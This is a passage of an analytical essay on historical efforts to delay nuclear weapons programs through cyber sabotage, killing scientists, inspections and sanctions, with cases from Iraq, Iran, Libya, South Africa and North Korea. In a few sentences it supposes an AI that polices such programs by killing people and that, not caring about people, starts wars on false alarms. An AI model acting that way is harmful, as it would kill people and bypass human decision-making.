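Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) may describe one of those other operations. It analyzes sabotage software from about 2005 that altered the results of computer simulations. Symantec concluded that the software targeted simulations of nuclear detonations, almost certainly to disrupt weapons research. The software spread to other computers on the same network, so repeating a calculation on a different machine would produce the same wrong answer. The attackers adapted it to as many as ten versions of the simulation programs, probably over several years.

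Albright told Zetter that Iran was the likely target of Stuxnet, although he could not rule out North Korea or Syria. There is evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally created it, but no government has taken responsibility.

Fast16 was aimed at design work, which is very hard to bomb. Engineers whose simulated bombs kept failing might have changed a good design, or blamed one another. Symantec thinks the software would likely have delayed a weapon, but it doesn't know how the engineers reacted, and an expert might have noticed that the numbers were inconsistent. This kind of damage has no equivalent of the IAEA's centrifuge counts, so nobody can say whether it delayed Iran by a week or a year. If American intelligence is right that Iran had halted its warhead work in 2003, there may have been little work left to delay.

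### What happens after discovery

Stuxnet went undetected for about three years and was discovered after it had spread beyond Natanz and crashed machines elsewhere. *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) counts more than 60,000 infected computers, over half of them in Iran. The spread, which helped to expose Stuxnet, was partly a result of its design, since software that has to be carried into an isolated plant on somebody's removable drive has a better chance of getting there if it is on many computers.

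Stuxnet did little harm on those other computers because it was written to act only on particular equipment. The larger worry was that somebody would copy it. Van Dine writes in *After Stuxnet* (2017) that it endangered no lives but that its code became widely available. Albright and his colleagues feared that hostile countries would feel justified in attacking American power grids with something similar. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies was less alarmed. His *In Defense of Stuxnet* (2012) notes that militaries had been carrying out cyberattacks since the 1990s, so Stuxnet did not introduce the idea.

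When sabotage is discovered, the attacker's main loss is the method, because the victim repairs the weakness and starts looking for others. The next operation then needs a new way in and fresh knowledge of the plant. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of cyberattacks as often temporary and reversible, and attributes this largely to how slowly human teams find targets and replace used-up methods.

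The Germans knew about the Vemork raid at once and repaired the damage within about two months. The Allies achieved a lasting result because they attacked again and Germany had no other source of heavy water. Iran could build more centrifuges, so a saboteur had to keep breaking them faster than Iran replaced them, preferably without Iran noticing.

Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring, because it depends on monitoring. The attackers had to know which controllers Natanz used and which software the weapons designers ran, and keep that knowledge up to date. In Soares's terms, sabotage may greatly reduce the number of people an AI would have to kill, but it wouldn't reduce M, the cost of policing, by much.

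Later attacks on Iran's centrifuges were less subtle. In July 2020 an explosion and fire at Natanz destroyed about three-fourths of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant, according to The Intercept (2021). Iran said it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains, a plan analysts connect with the Pickaxe Mountain site. In April 2021 another explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges there. Iran blamed Israel and within days announced it would enrich uranium to 60 percent for the first time. President Hassan Rouhani presented this as an answer to the sabotage, but Iran was also bargaining with the United States over the nuclear deal and might have taken that step anyway.

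## Killing scientists

Bombs and sabotage leave most of a program's engineers alive, and they can rebuild, as Iraq's did on a larger scale after losing their reactor. Some governments have tried to remove the engineers instead. In Gizmodo, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark say they have collected nearly 100 cases of "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025. Whitlark had earlier counted 48 cases in which scientists were killed, according to a summary by the Notre Dame International Security Center.

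### The killings before 2025

In the early 1960s, German engineers who had built rockets for the Nazis were building them for Egypt. Israel's Mossad targeted them with letter bombs and abductions. Tobey (2020), a former American nuclear nonproliferation official, recounts that the Mossad killed Heinz Krug, the head of a company that bought supplies for the project, and tried to kill an electronics expert. A parcel bomb also killed five Egyptian workers at the rocket factory.

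Israel's responsibility is well established. In March 1963, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion demanded that the Mossad's chief resign over the campaign. The Germans had left Egypt by the end of that year, but Israel had also been putting diplomatic pressure on West Germany, so their departure can't be attributed to the bombs alone.

On June 14, 1980, somebody beat Yehia el-Mashad to death in a Paris hotel room. He was an Egyptian engineer who, according to Tobey, led Iraq's nuclear program. Many people suspect Israel, but nobody has identified the killer. His death did not stop work on the Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed a year later.

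Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, was designing an enormous gun for Iraq when somebody shot him dead outside his Brussels apartment in March 1990. The killer left $20,000 in Bull's pocket, so the police ruled out robbery. Israel is again the country most often suspected, without proof, and Bull had reportedly advised Iran as well as Iraq. Iraq never finished the gun, but the project might have failed even if Bull had lived, because British customs officers seized parts of the barrel within weeks and Iraq invaded Kuwait that August.

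Attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers between 2010 and 2012:

- Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physicist, with a bomb attached to a motorbike (January 2010)
- Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer, with a similar bomb (November 2010)
- Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer, in a shooting (July 2011)
- Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, with a bomb stuck to his car (January 2012)

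Iran accused Israel, the United States and Britain of the killings. All three had denied Iran's accusations when Tobey first published his article in early 2012, and he called who was responsible an unsolved mystery. Most later accounts blame Israel.

On the day Shahriari died, another bomb only wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. Within months he was running Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, and Iran kept installing centrifuges.

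In November 2020, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed near Tehran in an attack that many people blame on Israel. He had led the Amad Plan, the organized weapons effort that Iran officially ended in 2003. The Washington Post reported that his death would have little effect on Iran's nuclear program at the time. Days later, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered uranium enrichment to 20 percent and restricted inspections. The bill already existed, but the killing seems to have sped up its passage.

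### June 2025

In June 2025 Israel stopped being secretive about killing nuclear scientists. During the twelve-day bombing campaign, its military published the names of eleven it had killed. An Israeli ambassador put the number at 14 or more, nine of them killed in the first strikes, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identifies 19 dead, but some of them were probably not targets. One was an artificial intelligence researcher who died after a building across from his home exploded. Another was the wife of a man on the Israeli list.

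Israel hit many of the scientists at home. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* says they apparently thought they were safe there because earlier attackers had struck on the drive to work. The institute says that many family members died. A reporter for PBS's *Strike on Iran* visited the building where the physicist Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi had lived and found about six floors missing. The strike had killed other civilians, and residents said they had no real idea that their neighbor was connected with the nuclear program.

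The killings continued in 2026. According to WHMI, the dead included Hossein Jabal Amelian, who headed SPND, the military research organization that succeeded the Amad Plan.

### How much one death can delay

Killing scientists could slow a program by removing skills that few people have, frightening others out of the work, or setting off a disruptive search for informants.

Tobey doubts that killing several scientists would deprive a weapons program of the skills it needs. Such programs involve hundreds of key people, and he finds it hard to imagine a country with enough scientists to run one but too few to continue after losing several. He thinks even Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, was very likely replaceable. An attacker also has to predict whose skills the program will need next. In a mature program, those people may be the technicians who run the machines,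 and foreign intelligence is less likely to have heard of them.

The Allies nearly made this mistake with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. In December 1944 an American agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket. Berg had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave evidence that a German bomb was close. Heisenberg gave none, and Berg let him live. Several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with Heisenberg, yet they tended to overestimate his part in the German program. That program was far from producing a bomb, so killing him would have delayed very little.

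Killing scientists delays a program by roughly s × t, where s is the share of the program's pace that depends on the people killed and t is the time it takes to replace them. If ten deaths slow a program by a tenth for two years, it loses about two and a half months. If the person killed was the only one who could do the work, s is 1, and the project stops until someone else learns how.

Killing scientists can delay even a large institution if everyone who knows how to make one essential part dies at once. The length of the delay then depends on how quickly newcomers can learn to make it.

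### Skill that documents don't hold

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that weapon design is slow to learn because it relies on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. If the people who have this knowledge die without training successors, a later program has to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about disarmament, but their argument applies equally to assassination.

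Part of the evidence in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" is how badly the Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated the job. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to the version of the article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Most of the basic physics was known at the start, but the laboratory needed so many people for practical work, such as molding explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting off many detonators at the same instant.

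Copying a finished bomb was also hard. The Soviet Union took four years to build a copy of the American plutonium bomb, even with a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't damage. The British resorted to adhesive tape to fill the gaps between their explosive charges.

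Experienced weapons designers are also scarce. American designers said a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but gave up.

The obvious objection is that the Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without extensive contact with anyone who had built one before, and their first tests seem to have worked.

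People sometimes add that newcomers relearned the skill faster than the Americans had acquired it. That is wrong about the first bomb, though often right about the step from there to a hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie's approximate dates give these intervals:

| Country | Years from start of program to first atomic bomb | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 7 |
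| Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 5 | 5 |
| France | 5 | 8 |
| China | 9 | 3 |

India took about ten years to reach its first test, and South Africa about eight to build its first weapon. All these figures depend on how much each government was willing to spend, and they include the time spent producing fissile material, so they are longer than the time needed to recover lost skill. A program that lost all its experienced people but kept its documents, equipment and uranium should usually recover faster than the Soviet Union built its first bomb.

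Weapons programs can also buy substitutes for some of the old skills. Computers now do calculations that once took rooms full of people, and Iraq bought furnaces for casting uranium and a press suitable for shaping explosives. Programs can hire experts too. The historian Michael Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach it about fast-acting detonators. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program fail more often and take longer, but probably doesn't stop it.

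An American experiment in the 1960s also supports the reply. According to Nautilus, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in under three years. But they didn't have to build the bomb, and building it requires much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. The two nevertheless accept, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

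The reply seems right about whether a determined state can recover the skill, and MacKenzie and Spinardi seem right that recovery takes real time.

### What the Iranian deaths changed

The eleven people on Israel's list are a good test of the argument because they had relevant experience. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan, six knew about explosives or how to detonate them evenly, and four knew about the neutron source. The institute argues that in such a secretive program, probably only a few people knew how all the parts were meant to work together. It says Israel also destroyed a copy of the program's archive.

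Iran had seen the danger of losing this knowledge long before. In 2003, at meetings about shrinking the Amad Plan, Tehranchi told his colleagues to document everything they had done, and Ali-Mohammadi wanted to keep the good staff. Israel later stole the records of these meetings.

Ten of the eleven went on to hold university posts. They were 60 on average when they died, so they had had two decades to train younger people, at least in the related physics. If Iran did stop its full weapons program in 2003, their own experience of it was also more than twenty years old.

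David Albright, who runs the institute, thinks the losses are serious. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he says in the Arab News article *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*. In June 2026 he told Iran International that Iran would need at least a year to attempt a bomb and would be much less certain to succeed than before.

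CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* argues that the technical knowledge remains and that Iran could replace its lost scientists over time. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We’ll Go No More Enriching* takes a more favorable view of the killings. It accepts that expertise eventually recovers but argues that the near-term loss is what matters.

These positions are closer than they sound, since nobody claims that the loss is permanent. The American estimate that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon didn't grow in 2026, although Israel kept killing senior people. The deaths may have done more to lower the odds that Iran's first bomb would work than to lengthen the time needed to build it. That could still matter, because a government that doubts its design may want to test it, and a nuclear test is very hard to hide. Iran could instead accept the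 doubt and build several bombs.

### Fear of being next

The best evidence for deterrence comes from Egypt. The German engineers there were working for a foreign government and could go home. Threatening messages reportedly accompanied the attacks on them.

Scientists who work for their own government are less free to leave. CISAC's *Hecker & Milani*, which argues against the killings, points out that Iran's government has also intimidated and imprisoned its own nuclear scientists. A scientist like Iraq's Jafar, who went from detention to bomb work, may have as much to fear from refusing as from taking part.

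In 2025, Israel tried to frighten a much larger group of Iranian scientists. It warned them on social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. One Iranian official replied that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, but the president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five, admitted that the gap would take time to fill. Outsiders can't tell how many recruits have stayed away, because physicists who turn down secret work are unlikely to say so publicly.

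### The hunt for informers

An assassin has to know where the victim lives or how he travels, so a killing gives a program's leaders reason to suspect an informant. The program can lose more staff in the search for that person. In August 2025 Iran executed Roozbeh Vadi, who had worked at a nuclear research institute, on a charge of giving Israel information about one of the scientists killed in June. There is no good measure of how much work such searches delay.

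Tobey expects the resulting secrecy to harm the attacker, who needs information for sabotage, export controls and diplomacy. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit Iran very well. After fifteen years of assassinations, Israel still knew where to find at least nine senior scientists on the first night of the 2025 campaign.

His warning about inspections has held up better. Inspectors need to know who does what in a program and to interview those people, but a government can say that naming them puts them in danger. Abbasi-Davani complained to the IAEA in 2011 that sanctions documents had listed the dead scientists' names and addresses, and he told the agency to "clear its name". Nine years later, after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran passed the law to restrict inspections. An attacker who kills scientists may therefore lose inspections, the easiest source of information about the rest.

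Tobey also feared that the killings would ruin any chance of a negotiated settlement and provoke revenge. Iran still signed a nuclear deal in 2015, but revenge is a more realistic worry. A month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, a bomb in New Delhi wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

### One person or an institution

Killing scientists seems to work best on a project that depends on one person and worst on an institution. Bull's gun is the clearest example of a one-person project, though something other than his death might have ended it. The Egyptian rocket project depended on a small group of foreigners and suffered badly when they left. Iraq's nuclear program continued after el-Mashad's death and later employed thousands of people. Iran's continued after the death of Fakhrizadeh, who was as close to indispensable as anybody in it.

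The cases are few and several are unsolved, so this is only a pattern. But it fits the formula, because an institution keeps s small by sharing the work and t short by training successors. The killings of June 2025 were an attempt to overcome both protections by removing many experienced people at once, before they could train replacements.

Killing all of the hundreds of key people in a program would cause a much longer delay, but the attacker would have to identify them all. That would be even harder in AI if many people have the necessary skills.

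## Inspection and dismantlement

Bombers, saboteurs and assassins depend on others to locate a program's plants, machines and people. Inspectors can find these themselves if the country lets them in, and can then seal or destroy the plants and machines. Iraq is the best test of this method. From 1991 it faced the most intrusive inspections any country had yet accepted, and after 2003 an occupying army searched it, so we know fairly well what the inspectors achieved.

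### How inspection works

A country under safeguards starts by declaring its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors check the declaration by material accounting, which is much like auditing a bank. They work out how much material a plant should have and compare that with what is there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

In a store of sealed containers, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, it is never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. For a large reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error with a standard deviation of 1 percent in the annual balance would be 80 kilograms. If inspectors raised the alarm whenever more than 132 kilograms seemed to be missing, they would do so about one year in twenty even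 if nothing had been taken. But a plant operator would have to divert about 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting it. A lower threshold would catch smaller diversions but produce more false alarms. In practice, inspectors draw up balances more often than once a year, which helps, but they face the same tradeoff.

Seals and cameras make inspectors less dependent on measurement because they show whether anyone has opened a container or moved equipment between visits. The faster a material could be made into a bomb, the more often inspectors need to visit. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

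Inspectors use other methods to find material that a country has not declared. In environmental sampling, they wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in particles too small to see. Enrichment plants shed such particles, which are very hard to clean up completely. In Iran, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites it visited in 2019 and 2020. The particles were good evidence that somebody had handled nuclear material there, but the agency then spent years asking Iran what it had been doing.

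Short-notice visits make it harder to clean up a site or move equipment. Under the Additional Protocol, which most countries have signed, inspectors can request access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They also rely on governments for satellite pictures, purchase records and defectors' accounts, which help them decide where to place cameras and swab walls for nuclear traces.

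A country can still refuse to admit inspectors, so there has to be a penalty for refusing. The IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the measure.

### What safeguards and bombers missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors made about two visits a year to Tuwaitha, the research complex near Baghdad where Osirak had stood. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it all there. At the same time, Iraq was working on a bomb in other buildings at the complex and at sites the inspectors had never heard of.

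Intelligence agencies also missed Iraq's effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives two reasons. The agencies assumed that anything so large that used so much electricity would be easy to detect, and they didn't believe that a modern program would use such an outdated method. Iraq had little need for spies to learn the method, because American documents describing it had been public for years.

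After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from fuel it had declared to inspectors, hoping to make a single bomb. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at a later visit, but Saddam was apparently willing to be caught if he had a bomb by then. The Gulf War stopped the project.

When the bombing began in January 1991, the coalition's target list included only two nuclear sites, Tuwaitha and a uranium mine in western Iraq. Planners had raised the number to eight by the end of the war. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty and classed sixteen of them as main facilities.

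Some of the hits were lucky. Coalition aircraft destroyed an electromagnetic enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat that was 85 percent complete, but the planners seem to have thought it was part of Iraq's missile program. They never attacked Furat, a centrifuge site, because they took it for an ordinary industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). The Pentagon told reporters it had "neutralized" Al Atheer, where Iraq was designing the bomb itself, but enough of the site was left for inspectors to have it blown up the following year.

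During the war, Iraq also moved nuclear fuel and important machinery out of Tuwaitha and left them in nearby fields. *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*, a CIA report published by Health.mil, lists burial sites and warehouses that were not bombed, and says that Iraq moved some of their contents after the war to deceive inspectors.

The damage assessments made during the war were much more optimistic. According to the GAO, they counted 16 of 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites as destroyed. The assessors may have been right about most of those sites, but their list omitted more than half of the nuclear program, so the count could not show how much of the program had survived.

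### How inspectors took the program apart

In April 1991 the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its weapons programs and let inspectors destroy them, and the sanctions imposed over Kuwait would stay until it did. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body called UNSCOM handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

The council could demand this because Iraq had just lost a war. *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* cites a demographer's estimate that 49,000 to 63,000 Iraqi military personnel died in that war. The coalition fought to free Kuwait, and probably would have even if Iraq had no nuclear program, but inspectors have rarely had such strong backing.

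Iraq at first denied having a weapons program. In June 1991 inspectors arrived at a military base near Fallujah just as trucks were driving off with parts of the electromagnets Iraq used to enrich uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment work within weeks. That September inspectors found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad office building. When they refused to give the papers back, Iraqi guards held them in the parking lot for four days. The Security Council supported the inspectors, and Iraq let them leave with the papers, which proved that Iraq had been designing an implosion bomb for a missile.

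The inspectors were still searching for a lot of equipment. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) lists centrifuge-making machine tools that Iraq had removed from buildings to keep them from inspectors.

Over the next few years, inspectors demolished buildings, wrecked enrichment equipment and had the last of the highly enriched fuel flown to Russia. But they missed a lot of what Iraq was hiding. When Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq expected him to talk and quickly handed it over. According to exportcontrols.info, it included more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of a special steel used in centrifuges, and enough carbon fiber for over 1,000 centrifuges. Iraq had kept all this from inspectors for four years, but had not been able to build a plant with it. A plant would have been much harder to hide than the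 materials.

By 1998 UNSCOM was monitoring more than 300 places, including breweries and pesticide plants that could have made biological weapons. The military analyst Cordesman (1998) counts 130 cameras at about 30 of these sites, along with devices that sampled the air for chemicals. Iraq stopped cooperating that year. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq again, and did not return for almost four years.

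Those four years show what happens to a dismantled program when nobody is monitoring it. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of mainly American, British and Australian experts, searched the country with what the Acronym Institute calls unlimited access. Its second head, former UN inspector Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had eliminated its nuclear program after the 1991 war (*Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, Arms Control Today). According to the Los Angeles Times (2004) summary of his report, Iraq's ability to restart the program had "progressively decayed" since then.

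The missile program recovered better. UNSCOM destroyed two large mixers for solid missile fuel in 1992, and Iraqi officials told the Iraq Survey Group that they had repaired one of them in 2002. Iraq also rebuilt a furnace for missile casings and tried to make a casing out of a piece of Gerald Bull's enormous gun, but the technicians couldn't weld it. Iraq had kept its missile engineers and factories because it was allowed missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometers, whereas it had no legal bomb program to keep its nuclear weapons designers in practice.

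Inspectors did not change Saddam's mind. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Duelfer concluded that Saddam "wanted to end sanctions while preserving the capability to reconstitute" his weapons. He seems to have been putting off nuclear work until the sanctions ended. That makes it hard to separate the inspectors' effect from that of the sanctions, which kept Iraq short of money and foreign equipment. The inspectors could hardly have held back the program alone, since Iraq mostly cooperated when refusing seemed likely to have serious consequences.

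### The child deaths blamed on sanctions

Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food before the sanctions, and coalition bombing had damaged its power, water and sewage systems. During the 1990s, many people came to believe that sanctions were killing enormous numbers of Iraqi children. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) traces this belief to three surveys. The table gives deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births.

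| Survey | Before sanctions | Under sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | 43 | 128 (January to August 1991) |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization, Baghdad, 1995 | 33 | 245 |
| UNICEF, center and south of Iraq, 1999 | 59 | 116 (1991), rising to 142 (1998) |

Two researchers estimated from the 1995 survey that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. One of them later sent interviewers back to the same women, and many did not confirm the deaths recorded in the first survey. UNICEF's survey was much bigger and looked more reliable. The agency said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

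But three large surveys after Saddam's fall, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, found only a slight rise in child mortality in 1991. All three put the rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000, less than a third of UNICEF's figure. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted. The government had supplied the interviewers in the center and south, while UNICEF ran the survey directly in the Kurdish north.

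Nobody has confessed to the fraud, so this is an inference, and parents do sometimes fail to report children who died long ago. The organizers of the 2004 survey suspected such underreporting and interviewed every household again, but the figures stayed low. Dyson's change of mind also gives the inference some support. In 2006 he still argued in *Child mortality in Iraq since 1990* that mortality had been greatly elevated. He gave up that view in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009), after seeing the first two of the new surveys.

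The sanctions still did harm. People went short of food and medicine, and child mortality stopped falling in Iraq while it fell steadily in neighboring countries. Dyson and Cetorelli blame Saddam for nearly all of this, which is more than surveys of child deaths can show. Nobody knows how many children died because of the sanctions, but the number was probably far below half a million. The lower toll matters for judging inspection because, by the old figures, the sanctions that backed the inspectors killed far more people than all the air raids on nuclear programs combined.

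### An invasion over weapons that no longer existed

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The following March, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. He added that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

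Iraq had made its denials hard to believe. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its weapons without witnesses or complete records, so it later had little evidence to show inspectors what had happened to them. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous. Intelligence agencies had missed most of his nuclear program before the Gulf War, so they had good reason to assume he was hiding something again.

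David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group before Duelfer, told Congress that "we were almost all wrong". RFE/RL reported that Duelfer could not completely rule out leftover stocks of chemical or biological weapons but thought there were none.

Reiter's count of American deaths and roughly $200 billion in spending covers less than three years of the war. Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely. *Public health, conflict and human rights* describes the dispute over a 2006 survey in The Lancet, which put the toll at some 650,000. Critics questioned its sampling and baseline. A larger survey by Iraq's government and the World Health Organization estimated about 151,000 violent deaths over nearly the same period, which is still about twenty times the toll of the 2026 war with Iran.

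Some American officials wanted to overthrow Saddam whatever the inspectors found, so the mistake about weapons may not have been the only cause of the war. But the claim that Iraq had banned weapons was the main public reason for the war, and the governments would have found it very hard to get support without it.

M, the cost of policing, should include the cost of false alarms, which can far exceed the cost of inspections even when false alarms are rare. To use invented figures, suppose that inspections cost $200 million a year and that the enforcer has a 1% chance each year of mistakenly starting a $200 billion war. False alarms would then cost an average of $2 billion a year, ten times as much as the inspections.

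An enforcer can reduce the expected harm from false alarms by demanding more evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more real programs, which raises p. It can also make each mistake less harmful by allowing more time for inspections before it attacks. In March 2003 inspectors were in Iraq and asking for a few more months, and waiting would have done very little harm compared with an invasion. An AI that did not care about people would count only its own losses from a false alarm, so it might be far less careful than a government ought to be.

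### South Africa, Libya and North Korea

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons without an invasion or a raid. It had built six bombs by the time President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the program in 1989. The government took the bombs apart, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed them in 1993. IAEA inspectors then had to establish that South Africa had not kept any others. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to compare the uranium it should have produced with the uranium they could measure. They could do this because the government opened its sites and files to them. It had reasons to cooperate, since the Cold War was over, Cuban troops were leaving neighboring Angola, and white rule was coming to an end.

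Libya had bought most of its program from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003 Western governments diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, renounced his weapons programs that December, and American aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment out within weeks.

The seizure probably helped, because Gaddafi could no longer deny what he was buying and had few engineers who could make the parts at home. But his officials had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March, and he had wanted to escape sanctions for years. American officials also partly credited the invasion of Iraq, which may have frightened him, and nobody can say with any confidence how much each cause mattered.

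In 2011, eight years after Gaddafi agreed to disarm, Libyan rebels overthrew and killed him with help from NATO aircraft. North Korea's government said the disarmament deal had been a way of making Libya easier to invade. NATO intervened because Gaddafi's forces were attacking a rebellion, and he had never had a working bomb. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm will notice that Gaddafi did so and was later killed. His death makes the next such deal harder to reach, because the enforcer has to offer a promise of safety that the ruler believes.

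In North Korea, inspectors found evidence of cheating, but the penalty for it failed. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. When inspectors asked to see two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

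A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production, and inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and exploded its first bomb in October 2006. Its allies would not support severe sanctions at the time, and a war could have destroyed much of Seoul, the South Korean capital. Inspectors came back for a while but have been out of the country since 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return as one of the agency's aims.

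### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | About 6,100, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
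| Highest enrichment | 20 percent until early 2014 | 3.67 percent |
| Estimated time to make enough material for one bomb | 2 to 3 months | At least a year |

A rough calculation shows why Iran would have needed about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Starting from natural uranium, this takes around 5,000 units of separative work. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do a little over 4,500 and would need about thirteen months. The permitted uranium stock would have shortened this only slightly, because it contained just 7 kilograms or so of uranium-235. Limiting only the centrifuges would have achieved far less, since Iran had already done most of the enrichment work for several bombs when it produced its old stock.

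Iran also had to let inspectors watch its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, so that it could not easily supply a secret plant. If it had tried to make a bomb in its declared plants, other countries would probably have known within days or weeks. Without killing anyone, the deal gave them most of a year to respond before Iran could make enough material for a bomb.

Critics of the Iran nuclear deal objected that it was temporary. The limits on centrifuges were due to loosen after about ten years and the limit on the enriched uranium stockpile after fifteen, and Iran gained access to large sums of money in the meantime. These are serious objections to the deal as a permanent solution. As a way of gaining time, it compares well with the raids, because inspectors could check how far the program was being held back, while the delay from a raid had to be guessed.

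President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, as the IAEA repeatedly confirmed, and then began to exceed them. By 2024 American officials thought Iran could make enough material for a bomb in one or two weeks. The deal allowed any party to bring back UN sanctions without a veto, and Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025. By then the bombing had ended most of the inspections.

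The deal failed because one of its enforcers left. A promise to reward compliance is useful only while the other side expects the enforcer to keep it.

### What the inspections cost

Checking the world's declared nuclear material is cheap. The IAEA's safeguards department has roughly 900 staff and contractors, and its regular budget has recently been around €160 million a year, plus voluntary contributions. The first three years of the Iraq war cost about a thousand times that annual regular budget.

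In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 places. In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days on such visits, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which averages to about 38 people in the field worldwide each day.

The IAEA's conclusions are correspondingly limited. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of the agency's own summary, gives results for the 137 countries that had accepted both full safeguards and the additional agreement. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still checking whether they had any more.

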